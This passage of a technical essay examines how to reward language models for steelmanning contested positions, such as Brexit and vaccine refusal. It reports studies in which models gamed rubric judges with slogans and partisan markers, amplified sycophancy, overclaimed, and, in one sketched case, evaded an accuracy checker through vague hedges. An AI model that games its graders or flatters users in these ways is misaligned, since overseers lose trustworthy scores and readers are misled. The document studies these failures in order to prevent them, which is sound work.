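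A better rule is that a model may improve the support for a position but may not change the position. It can add evidence, answer objections and supply premises that adherents would accept once they saw them, but it can't drop a commitment just because that commitment is hard to defend. Adherents can apply this rule if the developer asks them whether a draft is "my position, argued better" or "a different position".

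Developers can also plant this error by replacing an awkward commitment in an approved argument with one that is easier to defend. The grader should still prefer the original argument. A judge model that has learned to reward only strength will probably choose the altered one.

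## Adherents' approval as a training reward, and its conflict with accuracy

When adherents' ratings become a training reward, even a mild preference for flattery can change most of what the model writes. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed this effect for training that works ideally on a fixed reward:

new probability of a draft ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

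Here β measures how strongly training favours high rewards. Suppose a tenth of a model's drafts arguing for Leave flatter Leave voters, and raters give each of these one point more than any other draft. With β at 2, the share of flattering drafts rises to 45 per cent. With β at 4, it reaches 86 per cent, although the raters' preference is unchanged.

The researchers tested how often rewards score agreement above accuracy, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error, then scored them with publicly available reward models, which predict people's preferences. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. When the researchers then picked the highest-scoring of several new replies, agreement became more common on those prompts and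 less common on the rest. Optimization can therefore also improve accuracy when the grader rewards it.

Shapira and colleagues suspect that the problem is worst when raters share the user's mistaken belief, though they didn't test this. Adherents are chosen because they share the belief. The bias also favours whichever stance the prompt expresses, so it could inflate the scores of both a Leave case and a Remain case, and a comparison of the two would then look even.

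### Four habits that approval can teach

Reward hacking occurs when a model's score rises without the improvement the score was meant to measure. Nobody seems to have trained a model on adherents' ratings of steelmen and looked for reward hacking, so the evidence comes from related tasks.

A model can easily satisfy a checklist with slogans. If a judge accepts "take back control" as meeting the item "British voters should control the laws they live under", the model gets the credit without making the argument. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) reports similar mistakes in training on medical and science questions. The weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, often accepted an answer that was only on the right topic, or that met half of a two-part requirement. At the first check during medical training, three stronger judges unanimously rejected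 39 per cent of the points GPT-4o-mini had newly credited, and by the end they rejected 65 per cent. With a better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the figure stayed between 15 and 21 per cent.

Group markers are words that show which side a writer is on, such as "Brussels bureaucrats" in a Leave draft. A model is likely to pick them up early, because they already appear in good drafts. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied when a small model began exploiting a judge's known biases. They created each bias by adding a bonus to the judge's normal score whenever an answer contained a chosen feature, and trained the model on the total. In an instruction-following task, certain words were slightly more common in successful answers than in failed ones, and the model began exploiting the bonus for them at about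 step 116. Self-praise was less common in successful answers, and the model began exploiting that bonus only at about step 478. In two of the eight set-ups, the model never exploited the bonus.

The 2024 survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* gives a reason to expect adherents to like such group markers. It cites an experiment in which people rated weak arguments as more effective after a model had restyled them for liberal or conservative worldviews. GPT-4's partisan voice made little difference to how much its messages persuaded readers, so adherents may reward markers that add little to a message's persuasiveness.

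The best-known example of flattery is an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in April 2025 and began withdrawing three days later because the model had become too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but the company launched anyway, a decision it later called wrong. The user tests couldn't correct the reward because they too largely measured whether people liked the answers.

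Training rewards overclaiming when raters prefer a bolder case and don't check it. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models to write campaign statements for real candidates. GPT-4o-mini simulated 20 members of the public, and the statements most of them preferred became training examples. After the standard version of this training, the models won about 52 and 54 per cent of contests against the untrained originals.

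| Share of campaign statements flagged | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.0% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Populist rhetoric | 26.7% | 30.0% | 23.0% | 24.5% |

The increases are small, and a model did the flagging, but they occurred even though the writers had been instructed to stay truthful. The experiment tests approval in general, because the simulated public wasn't made up of each candidate's supporters. In a similar experiment with social media posts, Llama's disinformation rate fell after training, so the effect isn't inevitable.

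A checklist can encourage overclaiming too, even when the judge applies it well. In the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues examined, about 90 per cent of the weight was for things an answer should contain, and only 9 per cent was for penalizing faults such as errors. When frontier models compared answers using the medical rubrics, they preferred the model trained with the better judge on 86 per cent of prompts. Without the rubrics, they preferred the untrained model on 78 per cent. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and much longer. Mahmoud and colleagues describe the link with the rubrics' weights as correlational, but a Leave checklist should still subtract marks for false claims as well as award them for mentioning sovereignty and immigration.

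### A model that graded its own moral arguments

Letting the model grade its own steelmen would avoid the cost of both adherents and a separate judge. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, an October 2026 study from Google DeepMind, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet tested something close to this, hoping that a model rewarded for arguing well would also judge moral questions better.

They took 156 moral dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels, including *Les Misérables*, and used logic software to check that nobody could fulfil both duties in each. The model, a small version of Gemma 4, had to argue each dilemma from five ethical frameworks, such as Kant's or utilitarianism, which made 780 prompts. Training then worked like this:

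1. The model wrote eight arguments for a prompt.
2. The same model compared all 28 possible pairs in both orders, which took 56 judgments.
3. If it changed its preference when the order changed, the pair counted as a tie.
4. A variant of the Bradley–Terry formula that allows for ties turned the results into a strength for each argument.
5. Training made arguments like the stronger ones more likely, after a penalty for length.

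The judge was reasonably good at the start. When it preferred the same human-written argument in both orders of presentation, it agreed with crowdworkers' ratings 78.5 per cent of the time. The researchers then tested the trained model on moral questions that weren't in its training data.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places, on ambiguous dilemmas | 14.3% | 6.6% |
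| Advice is indirect or hedged | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sides with whoever tells the story, whichever side that is | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more decisive, and the order of the options affected it less. But it was no better at resisting a one-sided story, questioned the user's framing less often, and was slightly worse at understanding fables. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues therefore conclude that consistency isn't the same as validity, since a verdict can stay the same when the options are reordered and still rest on a false premise. They suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts adopts the easiest premise available, which is the one in the prompt.

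The model's arguments also began to sound alike. Under all five frameworks, it used "must" and "should" more often and gave fewer reasons introduced by "because". Kantian vocabulary fell from 21.9 to 18.9 words per thousand even when the prompt asked for a Kantian argument. Kantians might still have approved of these arguments, but none were asked to judge them. If the same thing happened with Brexit, self-grading could produce Leave and Remain cases in the same confident voice without stating either side's own reasons any better.

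The writer and the judge were the same model, so both changed. On human-written arguments, the judge's decisions matched people's about as often as before, but it left 47 per cent of pairs undecided, up from 34 per cent. So the consistency the model had gained in giving moral advice didn't carry over to its grading.

The researchers trained only one small model, once in each configuration, and no human graded the trained model's arguments. They did no run with a separate, fixed judge, so self-grading may not be the cause. Regrading with a larger model also showed a rise in acceptance of the user's framing, but the larger model flagged 54 per cent of the untrained model's replies, compared with the small model's 5 per cent, so only the direction of the change is reliable.

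Even so, the study is a good reason not to let a model be the only grader of its own steelmen. A model that rates draft A as an accurate description of Leave voters would write something similar and then approve it, whichever order the drafts appeared in. *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025) is more encouraging, reporting that a model improved on hard health questions by grading itself. But the model used rubrics written for each question, and doctors wrote those for the health benchmark. Self-grading is easier to defend when someone else has decided what a good answer contains, which for a steelman means the position's adherents.

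### When adherents rest their case on a false claim

Suppose a user asks for the strongest case for refusing a Covid vaccine. Some people refused because they believed the vaccines had killed more people than they saved. That is false, because the vaccines prevented vastly more deaths than the small number they caused. Other people refused because they were at low risk, objected to being pressured, or disliked needles.

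A developer could have the model report the false claim as the adherents' belief and correct it:

> Many people who refuse the vaccine believe it has killed more people than it has saved. The evidence on deaths shows this is false, but for someone who believes it, refusing is an obvious way to protect their family.

Another policy is to build the case only from premises that a well-informed person could defend:

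> People should decide what goes into their own bodies. A healthy 25-year-old who has already had Covid has little to gain from a vaccine, and it carries a small risk of heart inflammation, mainly for young men. Vaccinated people can still catch the virus and pass it on, so the case for pressuring others to get vaccinated is weaker than early campaigns suggested.

Alternatively, the developer could put approval ahead of accuracy. The model would then learn to assert the false claim whenever that raised its score. Nobody has compared these policies using a panel of vaccine refusers, so the entries in the table are predictions.

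| Policy | Endorsement by refusers who believe the claim | Endorsement by other refusers | Cost in truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report the claim and mark it false | Low, because the case contains its own rebuttal | Low, because it isn't their reason | None, if readers notice the correction |
| Use only defensible premises | Moderate, because it omits their main reason | High | Hides a reason that many refusers have |
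| Let approval decide | High | Mixed | Tells readers something false about their health |

When adherents' approval conflicts with accuracy, basing the reward on approval is the easiest policy to reject, because a steelman has to be honest. It would also reward the model for making false claims, which might lead it to make them on other topics.

The choice between the other two is harder. The corrected version answers a user who wants to know why people refuse, but it is a poor answer for someone who asked for the strongest case, because its main premise is false. Committed refusers may also see the correction as hostile, as people with strong views often see even-handed news.

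The defensible version is the better argument, but it doesn't support refusal by everyone. It works quite well for a healthy 25-year-old and badly for an 80-year-old with lung disease. The model overclaims if it applies the argument to both, but if it quietly limits the argument to the young, it replaces the adherents' position with one that is easier to defend.

The best answer to the user's request probably gives the defensible case and states explicitly whom it covers. It would then add, in a separate note, that many refusers also believe the vaccines killed more people than they saved, and that this is false. Keeping the correction outside the case makes it less likely to work as a rebuttal, and readers still learn what many adherents think. Refusers who hold the false belief will probably rate this answer below one that asserts it, and the developer should accept the lower rating.

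A model should also distinguish disputed claims from false ones. Any figure for what leaving the EU has cost the economy depends on an estimate of what would have happened otherwise, so a model can fairly call a particular figure disputed. The claim about vaccine deaths is false, so calling it disputed to please adherents would be another inaccuracy.

Some positions have no case left once their false claims are removed. "The vaccines contain tracking chips" is a factual claim, and an honest answer explains why people believe it and why it is wrong. In its 2025 post, Anthropic asks for the best case for "most viewpoints", which leaves room for exceptions, and for several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. Anthropic also asks for factual accuracy on every topic, but does not say whether accuracy or the best case takes priority.

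A workable rule is that a position merits a steelman if it has at least one serious argument that doesn't depend on false claims. Vaccine refusal qualifies, at least for some people, because it involves bodily autonomy and how much risk to accept. The number of adherents shouldn't matter, since a view held by very few people may have a good argument. Whether a model should argue for a cruel position is a separate question, and adherents can't settle it because they would approve.

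### Putting accuracy before approval

A developer might try to discourage false claims by adding accuracy to the reward, for example with a weight of 0.8 on endorsement and 0.2 on accuracy. Suppose a draft that asserts the false claim about vaccine deaths gets 0.9 for endorsement and 0 for accuracy, while an honest draft gets 0.5 and 1:

false draft: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.72

honest draft: 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.60

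The false draft scores higher because enough approval outweighs the penalty. A gate prevents this by giving credit for endorsement only if the draft contains no clearly false claims. The false draft then gets 0 and the honest one 0.5. *OpenReward* (2025) describes a similar design for a different task, in which a model gets credit for looking things up only if its final judgment is correct. Removing that condition made the model search too much.

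Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a model agrees with a user's false belief. The penalty is just large enough to stop agreement from becoming more common. It would need changing for steelmen, since a case for refusing the vaccine is supposed to support refusal. The gate or penalty should apply to the false claim but not to the conclusion, and it should not apply to a draft that merely reports what people believe.

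A model trained with an accuracy gate will learn ways around it. The sentence "serious questions remain about vaccine deaths" is hard for a checker to mark as false, but many readers will take it as the false claim. The checker should therefore judge what an ordinary reader would conclude. It may also be stricter with one side, which would gradually make the model's cases for that side timid. A developer can count how many drafts the checker blocks for each side and let adherents challenge its decisions with evidence. The gate also won't block a weak man, because a weak man can be entirely accurate.

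### The mean and the minimum

Once both cases have passed the gate, the developer has to turn two endorsement scores into one reward. Suppose Leave and Remain voters each rate the case for their own side, and the developer converts the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1:

| Answer | Leave voters | Remain voters | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lopsided | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Even | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

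A model trained on the mean learns to prefer the lopsided answer, and one trained on the minimum the even one. The mean also rewards improving only the stronger case, which the minimum does not. If the lopsided answer's Remain case rises from 0.90 to 0.94, the mean rises by 0.02 and the minimum doesn't change. If Remain arguments are easier to improve, a model can therefore keep raising the mean without ever improving its case for Leave.

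The minimum suits a request for the strongest case on each side, but it treats an answer with scores of 0.68 and 0.90 as no better than one with 0.68 and 0.68, so training doesn't reward the model for keeping the stronger case strong. Basing 80 per cent of the reward on the minimum and 20 per cent on the mean fixes this. Those two answers then get 0.70 and 0.68, and the lopsided answer in the table gets 0.54.

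The scores also need adjusting for each side's baseline before anyone takes the minimum. Otherwise, a lukewarm side such as the non-vegans would nearly always have the lowest score, and training would keep optimizing a case that might already match what people write.

Using the minimum score as the reward also makes the accuracy gate more important, because the model gains most by raising the lower side's score. That side could be vaccine refusers who marked an honest case down because it left out a false claim. Without a gate, the quickest way to raise the minimum would be to put the claim back in.

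*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) traces much reward hacking to compressing complicated aims into one number. Training usually needs a single number, but the developer can still record each side's endorsement and the gate's decisions separately, which could reveal a falling Leave score even when the total is steady.

### A proposed division of labour

Adherents, judge models and references can each do part of the grading. The procedure below is a proposal that no study has tested as a whole, though researchers have tested some of its parts, mostly on medical questions and creative writing.

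1. **Adherents rate a sample.** Recruit people from each side of many topics and have them rate the model's drafts alongside genuine arguments. Keep some topics back for the final audit.
2. **A judge model learns from the ratings.** Use a different model from the one in training, and check its errors separately for each side. It predicts endorsement for the drafts that adherents don't see.
3. **References cover what the case should contain.** Check drafts against several approved arguments and a checklist with negative items for slogans, insults and exaggeration. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) suggests leaving out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so that a model can't rely on a template that satisfies a fixed list.
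4. **An accuracy gate comes before the reward.** Drafts that assert clearly false claims get no credit. For the rest, combine the baseline-adjusted scores of the two sides, with most of the weight on the minimum.
5. **Adherents rate new drafts during training.** Retrain the judge on these ratings, because its original sample came from a model that wrote differently.
6. **Fresh adherents audit the finished model.** Use people and topics that played no part in training.

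Developers are most likely to skip the fifth step, since the judge's scores will probably look good. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model with their weaker judge, its scores kept rising almost to the end. But the model's performance on a separate medical test peaked at training step 200, and by step 450 it had lost a quarter of its improvement. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *EvoRS* that even a comprehensive reward system became unreliable if it stayed fixed while a model trained on writing and role-play. They had an AI agent revise the system using the model's latest answers. For steelmen, the revisions should draw on new ratings from adherents, and training should stop if the judge's scores keep rising while the adherents' ratings don't.

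The cost is manageable. Each round of 100 drafts would cost £700 per side, so the four rounds (the initial sample, two checks during training and the final audit) would cost £5,600 for both sides, excluding panel fees.

The audit should ask more than the question the reward was based on, or it could miss the problem that OpenAI's user tests missed. The auditors should also say what the case leaves out and whether anything in it is there only to please them. Some of the position's opponents should look for misleading claims, and experts should compare the case with the best published ones. The developer should decide beforehand which findings would block a release, so that it can't dismiss a serious objection because the average ratings are good.
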